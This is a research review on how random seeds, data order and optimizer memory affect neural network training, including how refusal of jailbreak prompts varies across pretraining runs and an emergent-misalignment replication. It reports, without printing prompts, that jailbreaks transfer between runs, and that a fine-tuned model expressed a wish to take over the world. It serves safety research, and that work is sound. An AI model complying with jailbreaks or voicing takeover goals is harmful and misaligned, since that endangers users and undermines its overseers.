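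Limited exponential growth could produce the same flat curve. Thirty passes through MNIST in batches of 128 take about 14,000 steps. Differences that grew by an average of 0.16% per step would increase about ten-billion-fold. Every initial difference in the tested range could then reach its maximum size, and the measured exponent would be close to zero even if the basins were not riddled. More precise arithmetic could make runs repeatable if the total growth is limited, but it would barely help if the basins are riddled.

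### Performance and reproducibility

A lower learning rate usually made runs more alike. But in most of the settings that Ly and Gong tested, training was sensitive to tiny changes at the learning rate that worked best. When they cut BERT's learning rate by a factor of 500, its churn fell from 27% to 0.1%, but the model trained less well. The runs may have agreed partly because the weights moved so little.

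Ly and Gong report no such trade-off for the VGG network trained on correctly labeled digits, where churn was 3.5% at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.4% at 0.001.

Whether reproducibility requires a worse model may also depend on what has to be reproducible. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of 13 learning rates, and a rate of 0.5 gave both the highest average accuracy and the smallest spread. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the highest one that does not make runs differ in true quality. A developer who cares only about average accuracy may therefore face no trade-off, while one who needs every answer to stay the same across runs may have to accept a worse model.

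### The argument that the variation is harmless

Jordan argues that in standard training, one network is rarely better than another, even if the two disagree on 5% of images, because the differences almost cancel over a large number of inputs.

To test whether some seeds produce better networks, Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and selected the quarter of runs that did best on the first. If these networks were better, they should also have done better on the second half, but they beat the average there by only 0.02 percentage points.

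The 60,000 networks described earlier show why. Suppose each network's result on an image were an independent coin flip, weighted by how often networks in general get that image wrong. The accuracy on the 10,000 test images would then have a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The actual figure was 0.149. Jordan proves that the small excess gives an estimate of how much the networks differ on the whole population of similar images:

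√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034 points

Without rounding, the estimate is 0.033. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it was 0.034.

Jordan traces the larger spread on the test set to a property called calibration. Among images that 30% to 40% of trained networks label as cats, about 30% to 40% really are cats. Networks therefore tend to disagree on images that are hard to classify. For tasks with two classes, calibration implies that the variance of test accuracy is about e/(2n), where e is the error rate and n is the number of test examples. With a 5% error rate and 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.16 percentage points, even if all the networks are equally good.

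One of the two exceptions Jordan found was unstable training. Across 1,000 runs of fine-tuning to recognize paraphrases, the true accuracy of the larger version of BERT had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, ten times that of the smaller version. Pretraining can also be unstable. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes four runs that differed only in their seed, two of which diverged. When no noise was added to the data, training did not diverge with any of 20 seeds.

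The other exception was test data unlike the training data. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, the true accuracy of the same 1,000 ImageNet networks had a standard deviation of 0.257 points, more than seven times the figure for ordinary test images. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution, Jordan calculates that 50 runs would typically include two whose accuracy on these drawings differs by more than 1 point.

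### Rare and adversarial inputs

An average can stay almost constant while behavior on a rare kind of input changes completely. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a particular jailbreak. If one model refuses all of these requests and another complies with all of them, their average accuracy differs by 0.01 percentage points, less than a third of the standard deviation that Jordan estimates for CIFAR-10.

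The cancellation also depends on the inputs being largely unrelated. Jordan proves that the variance in true error between runs equals the average covariance between errors on two randomly chosen inputs. That covariance is close to zero for two random photographs. But variations of one jailbreak resemble each other, and a model that fails on one may be more likely to fail on the rest, in which case the errors would add up instead of canceling.

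The ImageNet experiments contain an example of such correlated errors. Networks that did well on ImageNet-Sketch also tended to do well on ImageNet-R, another collection with many drawings, although the correlation explained only 14% of the variance. For every other pair of test sets, the correlation explained less than 1%. Some runs seem to have produced networks that were better at recognizing drawings in general, and this hardly showed in their accuracy on ordinary photographs.

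Average accuracy weights each input by how often it occurs, but an attacker can keep searching for a jailbreak until one works and then use it repeatedly. Models with equal average accuracy can differ in how long that search takes.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, also compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained with different seeds, and found that the models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones. After an early period of agreement the models diverged, and only the larger ones later moved closer together again. Rare tokens differ from adversarial prompts, so this supports the concern only indirectly.

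## Can fine-tuning depend on the seed without chaos?

Fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that behave differently. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five copies of a Llama model with 1 billion weights had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 after the same fine-tuning. Chaos could cause such a spread, but so could simpler mechanisms. Optimizers with memory give a batch more or less influence depending on when it comes, and training data often leave several behaviors equally acceptable.

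### Swapping two batches

Over a full pass through the data, shuffling changes only the order in which a model sees the examples. Suppose it takes one step on batch A and one on batch B. Let g_A and g_B be their gradients at the starting weights w, and H_A and H_B their Hessians. Plain gradient descent then gives, apart from terms of order η³,

A first: w − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

B first: w − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

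The terms of order η add up to the same total in both cases. The end points differ only at order η², because the first step slightly changes the gradient used in the second.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, which starts at 0, and its loss is ½(w − 1)² on A and ½(w + 1)² on B. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A takes the weight to 0.1, and a step on B then takes it to −0.01. In the reverse order, the weight goes to −0.1 and then to 0.01, so the two orders end 0.02 apart. At a learning rate ten times lower, the gap is a hundred times smaller.

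Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that momentum and Adam can make order matter at order η. Their running averages fade by a fixed factor per step, however small the learning rate is. With m ← βm + (1 − β)g and β = 0.9, a new gradient enters the average at a tenth of its strength and keeps pushing the weights during later steps. A batch near the end of a short window has had less time to act. If the gradients barely change over K steps, the one at position r has a total influence of

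1 − β^(K−r+1)

For two steps, this is 0.19 for the first batch and 0.10 for the second. In the example, g_A is −1 and g_B is 1, so training on A first moves the weight by about 0.09η and training on B first moves it by about −0.09η. The gap is 0.18η:

| Learning rate | Gap with plain gradient descent | Gap with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.00018 |

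Momentum makes the gap 90 times larger at the lowest rate but makes little difference at the highest. Sweeney calculates that, over a 16-step window with AdamW, a batch's influence falls from 0.815 in the first position to 0.100 in the last.

### Order noise in a language model

To test this, Sweeney fine-tuned an adapter for Pythia-1B, an open language model with 1 billion weights, on math and code. After some initial training, Sweeney copied the weights, the optimizer's averages and its step counter. Starting from this saved state each time, Sweeney replayed 16 steps on the same batches in many different orders, at several learning rates and with deterministic arithmetic.

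If the gap between two orders is proportional to η, its variance is proportional to η². If the gap is proportional to η², the variance is proportional to η⁴. On a plot with logarithmic axes, these powers appear as slopes of 2 and 4:

| Optimizer | Measured slope | Reduction in variance when η is halved |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.83 | 3.6 times |
| Momentum | 2.00 | 4 times |
| Plain gradient descent | 4.00 | 16 times |

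These slopes match the theory closely. In a broader set of runs, Sweeney also lengthened the momentum buffer's memory as the learning rate fell, so that it always covered the same amount of training. The slope then rose to 3.94, close to that of plain gradient descent, which is strong evidence that the fixed memory caused the lower slope.

The effect is local, however, because momentum delays a batch's influence without removing it. In the two-batch example, another 50 steps would raise the influence of both batches to more than 0.995. As long as the gradients stay nearly constant, the part of the gap proportional to η almost disappears. Adam can retain more of it, because batch order also affects how Adam scales each step.

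Reshuffling also limits the effect. Sweeney divides a long run into N short windows and calculates how their contributions add up, assuming that each window's influence on later ones fades. If each window has its own random order, the contributions partly cancel and the total grows like η√N. If the data always come in the same unbalanced order, the total can grow like ηN. After 100 windows, the total would be about 10 times the effect of one window in the first case and up to about 100 times in the second.

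The order of the training data can still affect results enough to reverse a close comparison. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 steps on two mixtures of math and code, using 25 shuffling seeds for each. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the mixtures differed by 0.00083 in average loss on held-out text, while the standard deviation between seeds was 0.00168. In one third of the possible pairs of runs, one from each mixture, the mixture that was worse on average had the lower loss. At a learning rate of 0.0002, this happened in 44% of pairs. The experiment compared whole runs, so optimizer memory may not have caused all of the variation.

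### Growth that looks like instability

In *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) tested the role of the optimizer's memory by resetting it. They trained two copies of an image network for a few steps on the same images, altered differently for each copy, and then trained both on an identical second batch. Training on the second batch significantly widened the gap between the copies' predictions in 35 of 50 combinations of network, dataset and settings. When they reset the optimizer's memory before that batch, the gap widened in only 22. The reset reversed the direction of the effect in 14 combinations, and runs without momentum gave the same results as runs with a reset. The optimizer's memory therefore amplified many of the differences, but some grew without it.

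Such growth can resemble chaos over a few steps. Suppose two runs with momentum differ by δ in a single gradient and share all later batches. With β = 0.9 and otherwise constant gradients, the gap between their weights is 0.10ηδ after one step, 0.19ηδ after two and 0.65ηδ after ten. Fitting an exponential curve through the first and last of these points gives an exponent of about 0.2 per step. But the gap never exceeds ηδ, so the exponent over a long run is not positive.

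Liu and Li (2026) prove in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* that, in a simplified version of AdamW with constant coefficients, a difference can grow temporarily even when it eventually dies out. In two small image networks, raising β₁ from 0.5 to 0.99 multiplied the accumulated effect of a disturbance by about 14 in one and 12 in the other.

They also varied the size of the disturbance. If training responds smoothly, halving the disturbance should roughly halve its effect, with an error that grows like the square of the disturbance's size. In Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights, predictions that assumed a proportional effect were typically off by about 4% for a disturbance one-sixteenth as large as the original and 9% for one a quarter as large. One image network became less predictable after 12 steps, as the two runs increasingly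 switched different neurons on and off.

The language model runs lasted only eight steps after the disturbance, so they do not rule out chaos. Even a chaotic system responds in proportion to a small enough disturbance until the difference has had time to grow.

### Behavior that the training data leave open

Optimizer memory explains how data order can change the weights, but not why two models can be equally accurate on familiar data and still behave differently on unfamiliar data.

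In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of their examples is an epidemic model in which cases at first grow at a rate of b − 1/D per day, where b is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The pairs b = 0.3, D = 10 and b = 0.7, D = 2 both give 0.2, so they fit the early data equally well. Yet the first epidemic would eventually infect about 94% of the population, and the second about 51%.

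D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the initial guess for D. This can happen without chaos. All pairs with the same growth rate lie along a valley of equally good solutions, so nothing pushes training along it. Distant guesses can therefore end far apart in the valley, even though nearby guesses end close together.

Training leaves much more undetermined in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

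An earlier study had already found a more extreme version of this in fine-tuned language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in data order and in the initial weights of the small classifier on top. On held-out examples like the training data, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

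The team then tested sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". In the training data, sentences that share most of their words often imply each other, so a model can score well by checking for shared words instead of working out who did what. On pairs with the two people swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research found that the models that did well on this kind of test and those that failed it lie in separate basins of the loss.

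D'Amour and colleagues showed that the pretraining seed also matters. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task. On a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. But the correlation between the models' gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that such a test result applies to one checkpoint, not to the method that produced it.

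The pretraining seed can matter more than the fine-tuning seed. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but accuracy on questions that combined the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%. When they fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, the fine-tuning seed made much less difference, except in models near the threshold for generalizing at all.

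Yang and Park traced the difference to how the models represented the cities internally. When they trained two poor models to match the internal activations of a good one, accuracy on the mixed questions after fine-tuning rose to about 28%. Training a poor model to match the good one's outputs left accuracy at 7%. Copying activations also helped in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights, but only when the activations came from deep layers. Models that give similar answers before fine-tuning can therefore respond to it very differently.

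Fine-tuning can be both underspecified and chaotic. When it is underspecified, the training loss leaves some differences between models uncorrected, and the seed, rounding or chaotic dynamics can determine which of the equally good models a run reaches. Safety training may be underspecified in this way, since many jailbreaks look unlike the harmful requests in the training data.

### Telling the explanations apart

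Three measurements can distinguish these causes: how the gap between runs changes with the learning rate, how it grows over training steps, and how it depends on the size of the initial difference.

| Cause | Lower learning rate, with more steps to compensate | Over many steps | Smaller initial difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer memory | gap from reshuffling shrinks | each disturbance has a delayed effect that levels off or fades | gap shrinks in proportion |
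| Valley of equally good solutions | gap remains | gap stays about the same | gap shrinks in proportion |
| Boundary between basins | separate end points can remain | gap can grow exponentially, then settles | fewer pairs separate, but those that do end equally far apart |
| Chaos | exponential growth stops at a low enough rate | gap grows exponentially, then levels off while the runs keep moving irregularly | gap reaches the same size, but later |

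Lowering the learning rate without adding steps could make two runs look more alike just because their weights move less, as may have happened with Ly and Gong's BERT models. If the number of steps rises in inverse proportion to the learning rate η, Sweeney's formula for reshuffled data predicts a gap between runs proportional to √η.

For the other two measurements, researchers have to perturb one of two copies of a checkpoint and train both identically, as Kwok and colleagues did. Comparing seeds is not enough, because runs with different data orders receive a new difference at every step, so the distance between them does not give a Lyapunov exponent, and because a change of seed cannot be made ten times smaller.

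The comparison has to include behavior as well as weights, because the weights of Kwok and colleagues' fine-tuned image networks moved apart even though the networks stayed in the same valley of the loss landscape.

For language models of practical size, the existing measurements are too short to detect slow chaos. Sweeney varied the learning rate over windows of 16 steps, and Liu and Li varied the size of the disturbance over windows of eight steps. In Farid's very small transformer, even the fastest-growing difference took about 74 steps to double.

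## Does refusal behavior depend on the seed?

Which harmful requests a language model refuses depends heavily on its pretraining run and only slightly on its post-training seed. The main evidence comes from Chang and colleagues, who gave the same safety training to models from 75 pretraining runs.

### Sampling noise and real differences

Before comparing trained models, researchers have to remove the randomness in each model's answers. In the models Larsen tested, this randomness grew with temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the answers to 5.1% of harmful prompts changed category between sampling seeds at temperature 0, compared with 23.6% at temperature 1. Across all temperatures, a single answer matched the verdict from many answers 92.5% of the time. At temperature 0, at least 9 of the 81 prompts that changed category for Qwen 2.5 did so only because the judge was inconsistent.

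Answers varied most on topics where it is unclear what counts as harmful. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers fall in the same category. By this standard, 89% of copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with none of the prompts about self-harm.

Even with the 20 answers per prompt that Chang and colleagues drew from each model at temperature 1, the share that are not refusals is only an estimate. If the true probability is 0.5, its standard error is √(0.25/20), or about 0.11. Errors of this kind lower the correlation between two models, so that even a model compared with itself would not reach 1. The standard correction is

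r_corrected = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b)

where r is the observed correlation between models a and b across all prompts. The reliability ρ is the correlation one would expect between two separate sets of 20 answers from the same model. To estimate it, the team split each model's answers into two sets of ten, calculated the correlation h between them, and allowed for the lower noise of the full set:

ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

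If the halves correlate at 0.895, for example, the reliability is 0.945. In twelve models from one recipe, the observed correlation averaged 0.930 between models from the same pretraining run and 0.767 between models from different runs. Dividing by 0.945 gives 0.984 and 0.812. Models from the same run are therefore nearly identical apart from sampling noise, while models from different runs differ by more than noise can explain.

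### Refusals across 75 pretraining runs

The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection of pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues used 25 recipes that differed only in their pretraining data, with three pretraining seeds for each. Every model had 1 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The team then applied the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO to each base model, once with each of two post-training seeds, which produced 150 models. They tested all of them on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and WildGuard, a judge model, labeled each answer as a refusal or not.

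| Comparison of two models | Same pretraining run, different post-training seed | Same recipe, different pretraining seed | Different recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation of non-refusal rates | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| How often one model's most effective tenth of prompts works on the other, relative to the first | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Prompts that work on one model at least nine times in ten and do so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
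| A lead of 10 to 20 points between two jailbreak methods is reversed on the other model | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

On every measure, most of the change comes with the new pretraining run, and changing the data adds little. A different run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes.

The third row understates the agreement because it isn't corrected for sampling noise. A prompt with a true success rate of 90% succeeds at least 18 times out of 20 in only 68% of samples, so even identical models would fall short of 100%.

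Most jailbreaks carry over to a new pretraining run. The prompts that work best on one model work only about 7% less often on another model from the same recipe. The ranking of jailbreak methods is much less stable. The most effective of 91 methods was the same in 67% of model pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of one recipe. A developer who repeats only the post-training of a tested model can therefore expect the list of known failures to stay largely accurate. After repeating pretraining, the developer could still start from the list, but it would miss some of the new model's weaknesses and include others that no longer matter much.

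Part of the agreement between runs reflects the prompts more than the models, because nearly all runs refuse the plainest requests and give in to the strongest jailbreaks. For 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate how effective each jailbreak method was and how readily the model refused each underlying request. After they subtracted both effects, the correlation between runs of the same recipe fell to about 0.42, while the correlation within a single run stayed near 0.95.

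The remaining differences are distinctive enough to identify a model's origin. For each of the 75 pretraining runs, the team took the model with the second post-training seed and looked for its closest match among the 75 models with the first seed. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. Identifying the pretraining data of an unfamiliar run was much harder, and they got 24 out of 50 right.

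Refusals of prompts other than jailbreaks also depended on the run, though less strongly. In the twelve models from one recipe, the correlation between pretraining runs was 0.811 for jailbreaks, 0.849 for harmless requests and 0.892 for plainly harmful ones. The choice of run therefore affects which harmless requests a model wrongly refuses.

The data may have had a small effect partly because the team compared similar recipes. The 25 datasets belong to five families, and many differ only in how the text was filtered. Models from one recipe, which kept only the top 3% of documents by an educational quality score, had an average correlation of just 0.647 with models from other recipes. The released DPO version of OLMo 2 1B, which had nearly the same post-training but different pretraining, had an average correlation of 0.636 with the 150 models. Larger changes in pretraining can therefore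 matter at least as much as a new run.

### The average refusal rate

The correlation does not show how often a model refuses overall. If one model complied 10 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their correlation would still be 1.

The average depends more on the recipe than the prompt-by-prompt pattern does. Chang and colleagues split the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates into three parts:

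| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

These intervals are too wide to rank the three sources of variance. Under a second judge model, Qwen3Guard, the first two switched places, with the pretraining run accounting for 49% of the variance and the recipe for 23%.

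One model is a poor guide to its recipe. A single model's average rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points as an estimate of its recipe's average, nearly as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation across the recipes' averages. In comparisons of one model from each of two recipes, the model from the safer recipe had the worse score 23.4% of the time.

### The judge and the size of the models

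WildGuard mislabeled many refusals as compliance. On average, it labeled 52.8% of the answers to jailbreak prompts as non-refusals, but a check against human labels suggests that the true figure was about 27.8%. It correctly labeled 97.7% of the answers that people considered compliant.

The judge's errors could make models from the same pretraining run look too similar, because these models often write nearly the same answer and the judge may misread both. To check this, two authors labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. With only three answers per prompt and no correction for noise, the correlations were lower, at 0.635 within a pretraining run and 0.479 between runs. The difference is 0.156, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. The pretraining run therefore still matters when humans label the answers, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

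The pattern does not seem to depend on the particular safety examples used. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with others from public sources, the correlation fell by 0.178 between runs, compared with 0.175 with the original data. It also fell in smaller models, by 0.204 at 150 million weights and 0.211 at 300 million.

It is unknown whether refusal behavior depends on the seed in models with more than 1 billion weights. A larger model that refuses almost every jailbreak would leave less room for differences between runs, although its few failures might still vary. All the models tested also used one family of post-training methods, without the reinforcement learning that many developers now add. The main obstacle to a larger test is the compute it would need. Repeating one pretraining run of a model with 1 billion weights took about 745 GPU-hours,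 and another team's runs at 7 billion weights took about 15,000 GPU-hours each on older hardware.

### Repeating pretraining from the same seed

The two reruns from one model's original seed, mentioned earlier, show whether the seed itself determines the refusals. Chang and colleagues gave each of them the usual safety training with four post-training seeds:

| What two base models shared | Corrected correlation after safety training |
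|---|---|
| Everything (the same pretraining run) | 0.985 |
| Seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| Recipe only | 0.814 |

Sharing a seed closed less than a fifth of the gap, so the seed did not determine the refusals. If it had, the second figure would have been close to the first.

Differences in equipment do not explain this result. Another team trained the original model with its own hardware and software, while both reruns used one set of machines. The reruns' correlation with each other was 0.851, compared with 0.839 between the first rerun and the original, and the difference is within the margin of error.

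Two further runs combined the initial weights from one seed with the data order from another. The correlation was 0.822 both for models that shared only the initial weights and for models that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for models that shared neither. This matches Summers and Dinneen's results for small image networks.

The small advantage of sharing a seed may not be general. On harmless prompts, the runs with the same seed agreed less (0.819) than runs with different seeds (0.851). The team repeated only one seed of one recipe, and their margins of error cover the choice of prompts but not the choice of runs. Even so, all three pairs of runs that shared the seed scored far below 0.985, so this seed probably did not determine the refusals by itself.

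The experiment shows that nondeterminism alone can change a model's refusals almost as much as a new seed does. But the team left the software's deterministic settings off, so the result does not rule out repeatable pretraining. Repeating a run with fully deterministic arithmetic would produce the same weights and therefore the same refusal probabilities.

### Why this does not prove chaos

Chang and colleagues also tracked how fast runs with the same seed separate. The distance between two runs' weights, divided by the overall size of the weights, grew from about 0.0000025 after the first step to about 0.019 after 100 steps. By step 2,500, the distance between the original run and its first rerun was already 86% of the distance between two runs with different seeds, and it ended at 94%.

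If the distance grew exponentially over the first 100 steps, its average growth rate was about 0.09 per step, so it doubled roughly every eight steps. But this rate is not a Lyapunov exponent, because rounding kept adding new differences. The learning rate also usually rises early in pretraining, so later steps could have added more to the distance than earlier ones.

Even exponential growth at the start would not establish chaos, because the growth could be temporary. Riddled basins are another possible explanation. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to repeat Kwok and colleagues' single-change experiments during language model pretraining.

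Refusals are even weaker evidence of why the weights differ. If safety training is underspecified, chaos, rounding or a new seed could each lead to different refusals.

### Repeating only the safety training

Rounding had almost no effect on refusals when it varied only in post-training. Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of three base models with each of four seeds. They changed only how the software divided the work among GPUs during supervised fine-tuning, which altered the order of additions and therefore the rounding. The corrected correlation between the original and repeated models was 0.9999, so apart from sampling noise the two were indistinguishable prompt by prompt. On each of seven sets of prompts, the average refusal rate changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

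The repeated models' weights ended about a quarter as far from the originals as the weights of models trained with a new post-training seed. Safety training may therefore amplify rounding errors, as fine-tuning amplified small changes in Kwok and colleagues' image networks, but the weight differences hardly affected refusals in these models.

Changing the post-training seed can shift the average more. As a check on their method, the team also trained OLMo 2 1B with three different data orders in the DPO stage. The three resulting models refused 55.6%, 49.9% and 50.9% of 1,212 jailbreak prompts, and a repeat with the first data order gave 54.1%. The models trained in different orders still had correlations between 0.981 and 0.989. A new data order mostly raised or lowered refusal overall, without much changing which prompts the model was least likely to refuse.

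### Seeds in other fine-tuning experiments

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, used adapters to train Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They repeated the training on three of their data mixtures with a second seed. At the end of training, the two seeds' refusal rates on harmful political requests differed by 4.1 percentage points for one mixture and 0.3 for another. With 6,000 test prompts, sampling noise would typically cause a difference of less than 1 point, so the larger gap probably reflects a real difference between the trained models.

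Other measures in that comparison are harder to interpret. The rate of wrongly refusing harmless prompts differed by as much as 8 points at one stage of training. But that test had only 250 prompts, so sampling noise alone could cause a typical difference of up to 4.5 points. The rate of unsafe answers on general harm benchmarks never differed by more than 2.3 points. López-Ávila and colleagues describe the comparison as a sensitivity check because two seeds are too few to estimate how much results usually vary.

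The range from 0.73 to 0.82 in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* came from a different kind of training, on 14,624 ordinary instructions and answers with no safety questions. The score is the share of 440 harmful requests that the model fulfilled, so it fulfilled about 40 more with the worst seed than with the best.

This range probably overstates the effect of the seed. The team drew the answers at temperature 0.7, which gives each score a sampling error of up to 2 percentage points. Scores from five tests of a single model could span 4 or 5 points by chance. The range was also the widest among several models, datasets and training lengths. But the seed had some effect, because the scores still varied at temperature 0, where training accounts for nearly all the variation.

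### Why ordinary fine-tuning may differ from safety training

Ordinary fine-tuning data do not specify how to treat harmful requests. The model can stop refusing some of them without any increase in the training loss, so how many it stops refusing may depend on incidental details such as data order. Safety data contain examples of refusals, so the training loss rises if the model stops refusing those requests. The seed should therefore matter less for refusals after safety training than after ordinary fine-tuning.

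Another experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* supports the first part of this argument. The team had the 1-billion-weight Llama model answer the same ordinary questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than one trained on answers written by people. After one pass through one of the two datasets, it was slightly safer than before fine-tuning. The loss of refusals therefore seems to come mainly from new content that pulls the model away from its earlier behavior, rather than from fine-tuning itself.

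Nobody appears to have tested whether the seed matters less after safety training by training one model with and without it on the same seeds, and the existing numbers do not show a clear pattern. Changing the data order in DPO moved OLMo 2 1B's refusal rate by almost 6 points, even though its earlier fine-tuning data included safety examples. In another experiment, described below, a model lost many of its refusals during DPO on general helpfulness data, but the loss was nearly the same for each of three seeds.

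### Models that differ only after further training

Two models that refuse equally often may still respond differently to the next stage of training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) showed this by varying the final pretraining data. The researchers made six copies of an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or text that discusses and criticizes unsafe answers. All six then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, and the same DPO on general helpfulness data.

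After supervised fine-tuning, the copy with safety text refused slightly fewer harmful requests than the copy with web text, 88.2% compared with 89.5%. DPO then removed refusals from both, but at different rates:

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Refusals lost, web text | Refusals lost, safety text |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness data | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |

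Neither kind of training was about safety, and both copies learned the arithmetic task equally well. The results are averages over three post-training seeds. With DPO, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.8 points, far below the 8.2-point difference between the two copies. With reinforcement learning, it was about 3 points, which suggests the seed may matter more there, though three seeds give only a rough estimate.

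The copies shared a recipe until the last 1% of pretraining, when they saw different data, so this is an effect of the data, not the seed. It still matters for comparing seeds, because the two copies would have looked almost equally safe in a test after supervised fine-tuning. Yang and Park found a similar hidden difference between models that differed only in their pretraining seed, although they measured accuracy on geography questions instead of refusals. No one has reported whether models with different pretraining seeds also lose their refusals at different rates.

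The order of the data mattered as well as its content. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and web text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over three benchmarks, DPO lowered refusal by about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 when it came first.

The refusals that remained were not especially selective. The copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

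The effect faded when the last 500 million tokens made up a smaller share of pretraining. By a slightly different measure, the advantage of safety text fell from 9.1 points with 49 billion tokens of pretraining to 3.0 with 504 billion and about 0.5 with 4 trillion. Five hundred million tokens would make little difference at the end of a full-length pretraining run, but developers often end with much more selected text. Olmo 3's selected text amounted to about 1.7% of the pretraining that came before it, more than the 1% at which Lu and colleagues saw the largest effect. They have not tested whether the same share has the same effect in a model trained for that long.

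## Do broader values and misalignment depend on the seed or the optimizer?

Safety training includes many examples of refusals, but developers also want models to behave well in situations the training data do not cover. How a model generalizes to those situations could depend on details its developer never considered, such as the order of the data.

### Path dependence

Alignment researchers call training path-dependent if small changes to the process can greatly change how the finished model generalizes. One proposed cause is that what a network learns first can prevent it from learning something else. Suppose two mechanisms both give the right answers on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Once the network has learned one of them, the loss is low and the gradients are small, so it may never learn the other.

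If training is strongly path-dependent, the recipe is not enough to predict how a model will behave. A prediction would also require knowing the order in which that particular run learned things, and two developers with almost the same recipe could end up with models that pursue different goals. But path dependence would also make some safety work easier. Early traits would tend to last, so a test halfway through training would better predict the finished model's behavior, and an early correction would be more likely to persist.

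The opposing view is that a strong enough inductive bias makes all runs end up behaving alike, whatever they learned first. An inductive bias is a tendency of the architecture and optimizer to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Fehlauer and colleagues' comparison of pretraining seeds gives this view some support, because runs of larger models came back into agreement with each other faster late in training.

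Both views could be partly right. If each optimizer has a strong bias of its own, runs that differ only in their seed will have similar outcomes, but switching optimizers will change the outcome. The effects of seeds and optimizers therefore need separate evidence.

### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

Emergent misalignment is a useful test case because the training data don't determine how the model behaves outside the training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as expressing a wish to take over the world. The training data contained no such answers, and a model could have fitted the data equally well by writing insecure code and otherwise behaving as before.

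Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained an adapter for each model on insecure code and another on secure code, with two seeds. A judge model then scored 720 completions per trained model from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the number of points by which the insecure version scored below the secure one:

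| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
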